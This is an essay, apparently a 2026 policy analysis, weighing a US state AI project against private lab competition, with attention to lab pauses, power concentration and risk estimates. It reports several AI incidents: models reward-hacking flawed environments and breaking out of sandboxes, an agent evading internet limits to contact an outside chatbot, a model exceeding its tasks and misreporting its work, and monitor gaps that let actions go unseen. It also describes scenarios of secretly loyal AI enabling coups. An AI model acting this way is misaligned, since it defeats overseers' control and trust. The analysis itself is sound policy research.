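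OpenAI had already made its promises depend on what its rivals do. Under a clause it added in April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every lab had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

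Both changes support the case for consolidation. A state project would have no domestic rival whose conduct could justify lowering its own standards. But officials could still use a risky Chinese release as a justification, just as OpenAI's clause allows the company to do when another lab makes a risky release.

### Why the labs paused in 2026

The labs' conduct in 2026 was better than these changes suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work several times, though no law required it.

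| When | What the lab stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to the tasks it trains models on | About a month |
| July and August | OpenAI: part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
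| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

The April freeze began with problems that Anthropic's own staff had found. Labs now do much of their training with environments, which are practice tasks where software rewards a model for succeeding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a model could win some of them by cheating. The company had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its real thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

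Few people outside the company knew about any of this, so public pressure can't explain the April freeze. Self-interest might, because customers don't want a model that cheats. But Anthropic also had a safety reason. It later trained a model on 80 environments with known flaws, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. The models Anthropic sells did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. A state project with the same engineers could find the same flaws, and its director could order the same freeze.

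OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's summer pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule this out and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

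Astra is the best example of a voluntary commitment working as intended. OpenAI had described the critical level years before it had a model that came close, and had promised extra safeguards during development as well as at release. The company said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In early September the company confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and began to release it with restrictions.

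Pressure from staff may have contributed to OpenAI's summer pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. That is plausible, but he doesn't work at OpenAI. OpenAI described the new safeguards as part of a broader tightening of its standards, but it would probably have said that whatever the real reason was.

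Anthropic's August pauses are easier to explain. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. It then stopped some tests and training while it built better monitoring. Anthropic was slow to take credit for the pauses. On 14 August it published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. It revealed the pauses at the end of the month, after it had resumed most of the work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

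An accident also set off OpenAI's September pause. On 20 September an agent in training was looking for information about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that it could still reach the system that looks up internet addresses, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot through it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

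OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet. When that proved false, the company abandoned the model involved and stopped similar work on all its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects the pause to different incidents, which had become public at about the same time. Embarrassment over those incidents may have made the decision easier.

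OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after using teams of AI agents to look for other ways out and fixing the ones they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. No law required an outsider to confirm that the fixes worked. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

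Commercial interest was probably the main reason OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond the tasks it was given and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company had made the model less likely to give up on difficult work, but a more persistent model is also more likely to overstep its instructions. Few businesses would pay for an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had good reason to hold the model back even if it didn't care about safety. Shelving the release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally.

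Accidents and internal tests therefore explain the pauses better than public pressure does. A state project would have accidents too, and its director could stop work at least as quickly, without worrying that another American lab would overtake the project. Learning about an accident would be harder than stopping work. Hugging Face detected the first attack, and OpenAI's public admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In a state project, an official could order every team to search its records, but only if the team that had the accident reported it.

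The pauses also show how little the labs have been willing to give up. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training, most of it for several weeks. No lab has yet paused for a year while its rivals continued. If pressure can't produce a long pause, losing it would matter less than critics of consolidation suggest.

### What employees achieved

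In 2018 Google's employees made the company give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After the contract became public in March, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

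The protest succeeded in three months, but Maven continued with other contractors. By 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to pay one of them, Palantir, up to about $1.3 billion for Maven software. Google's employees also lost some of their influence. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed from its principles the ban on weapons and surveillance that employees had won less than seven years earlier.

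"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition from lab employees, asked for much less. The signatories wanted Washington to work with other countries on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count by company made on the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
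|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, which lists more than 10,000 people at OpenAI. If the company has about 4,000 employees, the share who signed is closer to 9 percent. The signatories included unusually senior people, such as OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders.

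Their seniority makes the petition an impressive warning but a weak test of employee power. Amodei signed it, both companies endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios. The Google employees were asking their bosses to give up a contract, while the 2026 signatories were asking the government for something their bosses also wanted. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the text played down the danger. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer names.

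In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The government kept it secret for more than a decade. Staff at a state AI project could also petition the president, but they might not be able to tell the public that they had.

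### How long it took to stop atmospheric nuclear tests

Supporters of a state project can reply that governments give in to public pressure too. For example, the campaign against testing nuclear weapons in the open air changed a secret military programme that both superpowers considered essential.

On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Marshall Islands exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout reached nearby islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Housewives in Tokyo helped start a petition against nuclear weapons that collected more than 30 million signatures in Japan. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal to end testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

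The campaigners' best evidence concerned strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. It behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission had been measuring it in human bones since 1953, at first in secret. In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis started asking families for their children's baby teeth, eventually collecting about 320,000. The first results, in 1961, showed rising levels in children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

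The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. That November, tens of thousands of American women marched or stopped work for a day in protest. The two superpowers still carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

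Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling and the protest groups much of the credit. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also helped by frightening the leaders on both sides. The treaty also let both countries keep developing weapons, since it allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The public got rid of most of the fallout, which it feared and could measure, but the arms race continued less visibly.

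A campaign against a state AI project would have less to measure than the campaign against nuclear testing did. Any good laboratory could find strontium-90 from the tests in milk, whatever the government chose to publish, but nobody outside the building could detect an AI system learning to deceive its developers until it escaped. Campaigners would depend on leaks, official reports or an accident too big to hide.

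They would also have much less time. The treaty came nine years and five months after the Marshall Islands test. If a state AI project began in mid-2027 and the public took as long to restrain it, they would not succeed until late 2036. OpenAI released its first GPT model less than nine years before the end of 2026. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July petition, wrote that many experts think AI could start improving itself explosively within two years.

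Nine years may be too pessimistic, because the test ban needed an agreement with an enemy, while a president could halt a domestic AI project in a day. News also travels faster now. Congress cut off the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme less than a year after the public heard about it. Officials can move even faster when they are worried themselves. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration's export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). Still, the companies reacted to the accidents of 2026 in days or weeks, faster than voters could have made a government react.

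### Writing the promises into law

Congress could turn many of the labs' promises into legal duties for a state project. The law could list dangerous abilities, require particular tests for each, and stop training after a serious accident until an independent board allowed it to resume. It could also borrow from bills aimed at AI companies. One such bill, described by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

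A law would be much harder to abandon than a company's framework. Anthropic dropped its pause by publishing a new document, but a president would need Congress to repeal a legal duty. The White House accord that the labs signed in September is no stronger than their own frameworks, because nobody can enforce it. Someone who cares mainly about whether promises last could reasonably prefer a state project bound by a strict law to private labs bound by none.

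The government doesn't always obey such laws willingly, though. In 1976 Congress passed a hazardous waste law that covered federal sites, but the Energy Department maintained that its nuclear weapons plants were exempt. It lost that argument eight years later, in 1984, when environmental groups won a court case over the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had released huge amounts of mercury. The groups had to learn about the pollution before they could sue.

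A law would also become outdated faster than a framework that a company can revise. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023 and by August 2026 thought it needed rewriting. Congress could let a technical board update the details, but the board could loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and the president might choose its members.

Some of the restraint in 2026 went further than any rule would have required. No legislator would have thought to make Anthropic freeze its training environments in April, because only its engineers knew how many were flawed. In February, the engineers had thrown away three days of training on a new model after noticing it was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. A law can set a minimum, but decisions like these depend on managers who listen to their engineers and are willing to lose time.

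A single project would also leave no other American lab to compare it with. In August reporters could ask why Anthropic was not pausing when OpenAI was, and two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused. Researchers could also compare the labs when deciding where to work. Their bargaining position would be strongest just before a state project began, while it still needed them and they were still free to say publicly what it would take for them to join.

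## Would one state project put too much power in too few hands?

Once those researchers had joined, they would have no other American lab to move to. Everyone else who needed the most advanced AI would also depend on the project. Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because of the power this lack of alternatives would give it.

### What rivals do for everyone else

Merging the labs would remove the outsiders best able to catch wrongdoing. If a developer secretly biased a model in its own favour, another frontier lab would have the skill to notice and a commercial reason to say so. A single project would also have less need to convince customers that its models served their interests rather than its own.

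Fewer people might get to use advanced AI, too. Competing labs have to sell good models soon, at prices people can afford, or lose customers to one another. A state project could keep its best models for itself. This would matter more with future AI than with today's chatbots. If the federal government alone had AI that could do the work of thousands of lawyers, analysts and programmers, newspapers, opposition parties and state governments would have to challenge it with much weaker tools.

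Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to grow closer to the White House, because the president has limited time and can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five companies. The project would gain access to the government's money, legal powers and armed forces, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Congress could limit all these effects. It could make the project license its models to many companies, publish what the models can do, and stay out of advertising, media investments and political lobbying. But Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be easier to abandon than competition. If the law required the project to release each model within three months, a director who wanted to keep one for a year would need a waiver, and the officials who could grant it might want the delay too. A private lab that held back its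 best model for a year would lose business to its rivals even if no rule forbade the delay.

Competition can fail too, because it restrains a lab only while others are close behind. It is weakest when one lab has a long lead, which is also when that lab is most dangerous. Rules can work, since most American presidents have obeyed the constitutional limits on their power. One reason is that a president who ignored the courts or refused to leave office would need help from thousands of officials and soldiers, many of whom would refuse, though AI could make their help unnecessary.

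### Seizing power without helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They assume AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, a level far beyond what existed when they wrote. They don't claim to know how many leaders would try.

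Even an ordinary coup may need few active participants. About 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But both coups succeeded because the rest of each country's army didn't stop them. In a mature democracy, plotters can expect other soldiers to resist.

Robot soldiers might not refuse illegal orders. A government could buy weapons that follow both the law and the president's orders, without settling which comes first. It would have legitimate reasons to do so, since the president commands the armed forces and few generals want a drone that questions the legality of its orders during combat. But if the president and the courts disagreed about what was legal, the weapons might follow the president's orders. He could also replace civil servants with AI that put his instructions first and would not resign in protest or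 leak to a reporter.

A state project would make such loyalty easier to arrange, because the president would be in charge of the people building the systems as well as the people using them. A private supplier can refuse, as Anthropic did, but the Pentagon had other suppliers and has since shut Anthropic out of defence work. Private competition is therefore a weak defence against this danger, and laws on how the government uses AI would be a stronger one. Davidson and colleagues propose that armed forces buy AI from several developers, and that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Congress could impose the limit on command no matter who built the models, but a single project would leave the armed forces with only one developer.

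### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Making a leading model reliably loyal to one person would be much harder and would take many skilled people, any of whom might reveal the plan. If AI did the research instead, a chief executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build the same loyalty into its successor, until the army was using weapons designed by AI that secretly served the chief executive.

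Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI projects are the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and in one of their fictional scenarios the US government loses control of its own project this way. In 2030 it merges frontier AI development under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself, and the military's tests don't detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

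If several labs had similar abilities, the army could use one lab's models to check another's for hidden loyalties. Outsiders might be unable to properly inspect the models of a project with a long lead, so the project would have to inspect itself, perhaps with AI inspectors that shared the same hidden loyalty. However, Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would have caught him planting one.

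### Keeping the best AI for a few

A small group could also get a dangerous advantage without disloyal AI, by being the only people with access to the best models. They could use these models to break into military systems, plan election campaigns or look for gaps in the constitution. The advantage might grow quickly once AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A lab four months behind might then be hopelessly outmatched.

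In a private race, the gap between the leading labs may be short, though it could still be decisive. A merged project would have no American competitor, and Davidson and colleagues think government centralization could give it a lead of many years. Access inside a private lab can also be limited to a few people. A chief executive could demand a version of the model without safeguards or monitoring, and employees would find it hard to stop him. Congress could require a state project to give access to independent auditors and members of both parties. This might work better than trusting a company's board, if the president and the project's director obeyed the law.

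### More labs, more people who might try

Having several labs also puts more people in a position to seize power. A commenter on the Forethought note makes a similar argument about misaligned AI, saying that fewer projects would mean less risk because each one adds another chance of disaster.

The same arithmetic applies to people who might try to seize power. Suppose the president and the head of each frontier project each have a 2 percent chance of trying to do so with AI. With one project, that makes two people, and if half of all attempts succeed, the total risk is about 2 percent. With five labs, it makes six people, but if rivals stop all but one in twenty attempts, the total risk falls to about 0.6 percent. In this example, five labs are safer than one project as long as fewer than one attempt in six succeeds.

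Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why adding labs doesn't always help. The first rival may be a very useful check, while the sixth adds little. Later in the same discussion, a defender of the Forethought note wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

A person who seized power this way might not keep it. He would have to trust his AI systems to act for him, with few people left to check them, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, they could take power for themselves. So even someone who worries only about losing control of AI has a reason to care about power concentration.

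### If a company won instead

Supporters of consolidation can reply that a private race might end with the same power in the hands of one company and its unelected chief executive. Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a company automates its own research, earns and raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which he uses against military and government leaders. A company might also gain this power legally. If it kept growing much faster than the rest of the economy, it could eventually buy most valuable assets.

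A private lab's board may not be able to keep too much power out of too few hands. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. Voters can at least remove the president who oversees a state project, as long as elections still work.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI then improved itself fast enough, the project might be able to run nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone from building a rival. The project would then in effect govern the world until it chose to give up power.

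Companies don't design their rules to restrain political power, and nobody has tested whether those rules can. A chief executive might outwit or ignore his board. Even if he didn't, control would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society. Democratic governments have more experience of political power and a better claim to it. Forethought also expects that the government would take over a private project before it gained such power, but in a hurry and without involving allies. On this view, planning a public project in advance is safer than improvising one in a crisis.

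This is a good argument, but Forethought's note covers only what would be desirable if the first project might come to rule the world. Forethought does not claim that a government-led project would be better overall, and it accepts that a private company is less likely than a government project to reach that position, because the company's own government has an army and can take the company over. An American state project would have no stronger American authority above it, though other countries might be able to restrain it with threats.

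A company is therefore less likely than a state project to end up ruling everyone, but might be a worse ruler if it did. Which of these matters more depends on how likely the government is to stop a company in time. If AI improves over several years, officials will probably notice and step in, but if it improves enormously in a few months, they may not understand what has happened until the company is too strong to stop.

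### One government or several

The world government argument is also for a different project from the one Washington would probably build. Forethought wants a coalition of democracies to run it, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date set for renegotiating it. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model or attack the data centres.

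Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites, is a partial precedent. It began under temporary agreements, with the United States holding about 61 percent of the votes, and its members later negotiated permanent ones. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. But owning communications satellites never gave anyone a chance to rule everyone else, so the United States would be giving up much more by sharing AGI. Its present leaders are also trying to build AGI first.

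A project controlled by the United States alone would lack the protection other governments could provide. Someone persuaded by *AGI and World Government* could therefore support a multilateral project but oppose an American one.

### Bostrom's two vetoes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave AGI development to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he imagines one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction.

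In this model the government can forbid a company to develop or sell something, and the company can decline to make something the government wants. A dangerous plan therefore needs the agreement of both, whereas in a state project it would need only the government's.

Bostrom also disputes the claim that public ownership is more democratic. An American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people, and even Americans might have little control over it. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned about it after President Roosevelt died.

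Bostrom tries to measure the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in a state project and foreigners had none, the coefficient for the world would be 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92. But this comparison treats a vote and a share as the same kind of thing. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would have a lot of influence over the companies, while an American with no savings would have less influence than in a democratic state project.

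A company's veto may also fail if it has competitors because, as Bostrom points out, one of them may make the harmful product it refuses to make. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon largely followed this pattern. The veto is strongest when the company has no competitors, but then no rival can inspect its models or limit its power. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

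The government may also refuse to respect the company's veto, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic. Bostrom would make seizure harder by giving powerful people in many countries a stake in the companies and by spreading data centres across several countries. He would also want the United States to give up some of its power over the companies, but a government that thought AGI vital to its security seems unlikely to agree.

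A veto works only if one of the two parties knows about a plan and objects to it. It would not stop a president and a chief executive working together, or a chief executive who had secretly built a loyalty into a model that the government believed was safe. Still, two independent organizations are harder to corrupt than one, and when they disagree, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did, the public may find out.

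### A project that may only train models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise that keeps a single project but limits what it can do. The project would carry out pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, and test the resulting models for safety. Private companies, perhaps more than five, would get access to models almost as good as the project's best, adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them. The project itself would not be allowed to sell AI, or to use it to make money or influence politics.

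This design could end much of the race among domestic labs without giving one organization control over who gets AI and at what price. Customers could switch suppliers, and the project would have no profits to spend on lobbying. But it could fail in several ways.

The project would have to use its own models, both to help with research and to find out whether they were dangerous. Its staff would therefore have the best AI in the country, while the companies had slightly older models. If progress became as fast as Davidson thinks possible, those older models could be far less capable.

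The boundary between training a model and adapting it is also hard to draw. Much of a model's training now comes after pre-training, in practice environments like the ones Anthropic had to fix in April. If the companies did this part, they could race one another and cut corners, but if the project did it, they would receive nearly finished systems and have less independence.

Any flaw or hidden loyalty in the original model could reach every company's products. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could design a secret loyalty to survive later training, so adapting the model might not remove it. An army that bought from five suppliers so that each could check the others might get five versions of the same compromised system.

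Officials could also waive the rules that limit the project. The armed forces would want its best model immediately, and in an emergency a president could order the project to provide it. Officials could reward friendly companies with early access, or make critics wait longer for it.

Congress could make such abuses harder. It could require same-day access for every licensed company, a record of each use of the project's internal models, and approval from both the legislature and the president for any exception. It could also send independent auditors to examine the training data and code. But to search so much material for a well-hidden loyalty, the auditors would need an AI nearly as capable as the project's own. They could not safely borrow one from the project, and under this design no other American organization would be allowed to train one.

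## If state control would be worse, does it follow that advocates should oppose it?

If a state project would be more dangerous than the private race, advocates would have good reason to hope it never happens, but not necessarily to campaign against it. A campaign would use money, staff time and political goodwill that might prevent more harm elsewhere. Whether to campaign also depends on what would happen without the project, how far advocates could change its chances, and whether anyone could later undo the decision to consolidate.

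### A worked comparison

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the private race has a 20 percent chance of ending in loss of control and a 3 percent chance of ending with someone seizing power. A state project eases the race but concentrates power, so the chance of loss of control falls to 15 percent and the chance of a power seizure rises to 10 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both in the private race is 0.80 × 0.97, or 77.6 percent, which leaves a 22.4 percent chance of disaster. The same calculation for the state project gives 23.5 percent.

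| | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private race | 20% | 3% | 22.4% |
| State project | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| State project with better safety rules | 12% | 10% | 20.8% |
| Regulated private development | 12% | 3% | 14.6% |

The state project is worse than the private race by only 1.1 percentage points. If better rules cut its risk of losing control from 15 to 12 percent, it becomes the safer of the two.

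Small changes in the other assumptions can also change which option is safer. In this example, the state project removes a quarter of the private race's loss-of-control risk. If that proportion stays the same, the state project becomes safer once that risk passes about 24 percent. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. If he meant only loss of control, the state project would be very slightly safer by his estimate.

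The totals also depend on whether the two risks are independent. If people seized power only in cases where AI had also escaped control, the totals would be 20 percent for the private race and 15 percent for the state project.

### What a campaign could save

Now suppose a campaign lowers the chance of a state project from 30 percent to 28 percent. It replaces a 23.5 percent risk with a 22.4 percent risk in only 2 cases out of 100, so it lowers the overall risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

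The same advocates could instead try to make a state project safer, for example by persuading Congress to let an independent board stop its training runs. If they lowered the project's total risk by 1 point, this would help in the 30 percent of cases where the project went ahead, so it would reduce expected risk by 0.3 points, nearly 14 times as much as the campaign would.

The case for opposition is stronger when the project is worse and the political fight is closer. Suppose officials plan a project with a 40 percent chance of disaster, perhaps because it has military deadlines and no outside review. A campaign that made the project 10 points less likely to go ahead would reduce the overall risk by 10 percent of the 17.6-point difference from the private race, or about 1.8 points, which is six times the reduction from making the project 1 point safer.

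| What advocates do | Risk of the state project | What changes | Risk saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose a slightly worse project | 23.5% | Its likelihood falls by 2 points | 0.02 points |
| Improve that project | 23.5% | Its risk falls by 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Oppose a much worse project | 40% | Its likelihood falls by 10 points | 1.8 points |

Making a project safer can also make it more likely to happen, because politicians will find it easier to defend. This hardly matters if the project is only slightly worse than the private race. But if advocates made the 40 percent project 1 point safer and also 2 points more likely, they would slightly increase the overall risk.

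Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson advise people to improve either outcome rather than try to change which one happens, because they think how projects are designed matters more than how many there are. They especially favour work that would help in both cases, such as better security technology and ways to stop anyone from giving an AI system secret loyalties. In the worked example, work that made AI 1 point safer whoever developed it would reduce the overall risk by the full point.

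Another example is the proposal in *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that governments publish their methods for keeping AI under control. A rival that copied these methods would be less likely to cause a disaster, and many of the methods would not help it build a more powerful model. The essay acknowledges that some would, and proposes removing the sensitive details where possible. It also notes that many proposals to pause AI apply only to companies. Advocates could easily fix this by writing their bills to also cover federal agencies and contractors.

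Forethought's advice works only if advocates can improve a state project. In the example, improving the project beats the small campaign if it makes the project at least 0.07 points safer. Even that small gain could be lost if a president waived the new rules or officials classified the evidence that they had broken them. Hadshar and Davidson themselves say they have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Advocates who share this doubt have more reason to oppose a state project than the advice suggests.

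### Is consolidation inevitable?

Some people think opposition is pointless because the government will take over frontier AI whatever advocates do. Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

The most careful estimate comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, the participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build it, assuming it first appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent.

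Only 14 points of that 34 percent, the chance of a consortium of several labs, are clearly consolidation. The rest includes a 9 percent chance that the government hires a single company, and smaller chances that it uses its own laboratory, nationalizes one company or compels one to help. The 30 percent in the worked example may therefore be too high. If it is, opposing a state project and improving one would both be less valuable than work that helps in either case.

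Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed the participants a list of 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the past advances in AI, so the list can support either expectation, depending on which cases seem most relevant. Several participants thought competition with China would push the government to act. Others thought the government would support private companies instead, or would move too slowly to start a project in time. Three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's forecast. The result is an informed guess by 11 people, made before the Anthropic dispute and the attack on Hugging Face.

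In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The present administration also seems reluctant to take control. Robles' *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

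Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments for inevitability. The first is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the revenue and both cover their costs. The second is that the leading lab will improve its AI so quickly that nobody can catch up. They suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps also sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. The third is that national security will force the government to get involved. They agree, but point out that the government can get involved through defence contracts and partnerships.

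The answer about national security is the most convincing. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, a forum post on how the government might control the labs, doubted that owning them would give the government much that it couldn't get by other means. The answer about a runaway leader is weaker, because making a lab share its models would require strong regulation of the kind Congress has so far failed to pass.

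Hadshar and Davidson accept that if a state project were certain, it would be better to start shaping it early. Campaigning against the project would then not reduce the risk at all, while making it 1 point safer would reduce the risk by the full point. But advocates should be careful about saying publicly that a state project is certain. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that such claims could lead other countries to start their own projects, which might persuade the US government to start one.

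### Would opposition protect an unregulated race?

People who oppose a state project may hope for regulated private development, but if they win, they may just get more of the private race. The Common Dreams article says that the United States has no licensing for frontier AI, no required independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt a dangerous system. This slightly overstates the problem, since the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks. But it improvised that decision and did not have to follow any settled safety standard.

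In the worked example, the safer version of the state project carries a 20.8 percent risk. If Congress offers that version and opponents defeat it, the risk falls to 14.6 percent under regulated private development but rises to 22.4 percent under the private race. Defeating the project therefore lowers the expected risk only if regulated private development has more than about a one in five chance of replacing it.

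Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) give a reason to worry about leaving the companies alone. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI, but that market incentives came to drive both companies. If they are right, replacing the present labs with more idealistic ones wouldn't help for long.

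Hadshar and Davidson point out that a good state project and good regulation both depend on a competent government, so a country that can have one can probably have the other. A government that can't write sensible rules for five companies is unlikely to run one large project safely. So the private race and a state project would be most dangerous in roughly the same conditions.

Advocates who oppose consolidation can reduce the risk of protecting the race between labs by also campaigning for binding rules. They would have to turn down some help from free-market groups that oppose both consolidation and such rules. They could also decide in advance which version of a state project they would accept if Congress refused to regulate the labs.

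### Would opponents lose their influence?

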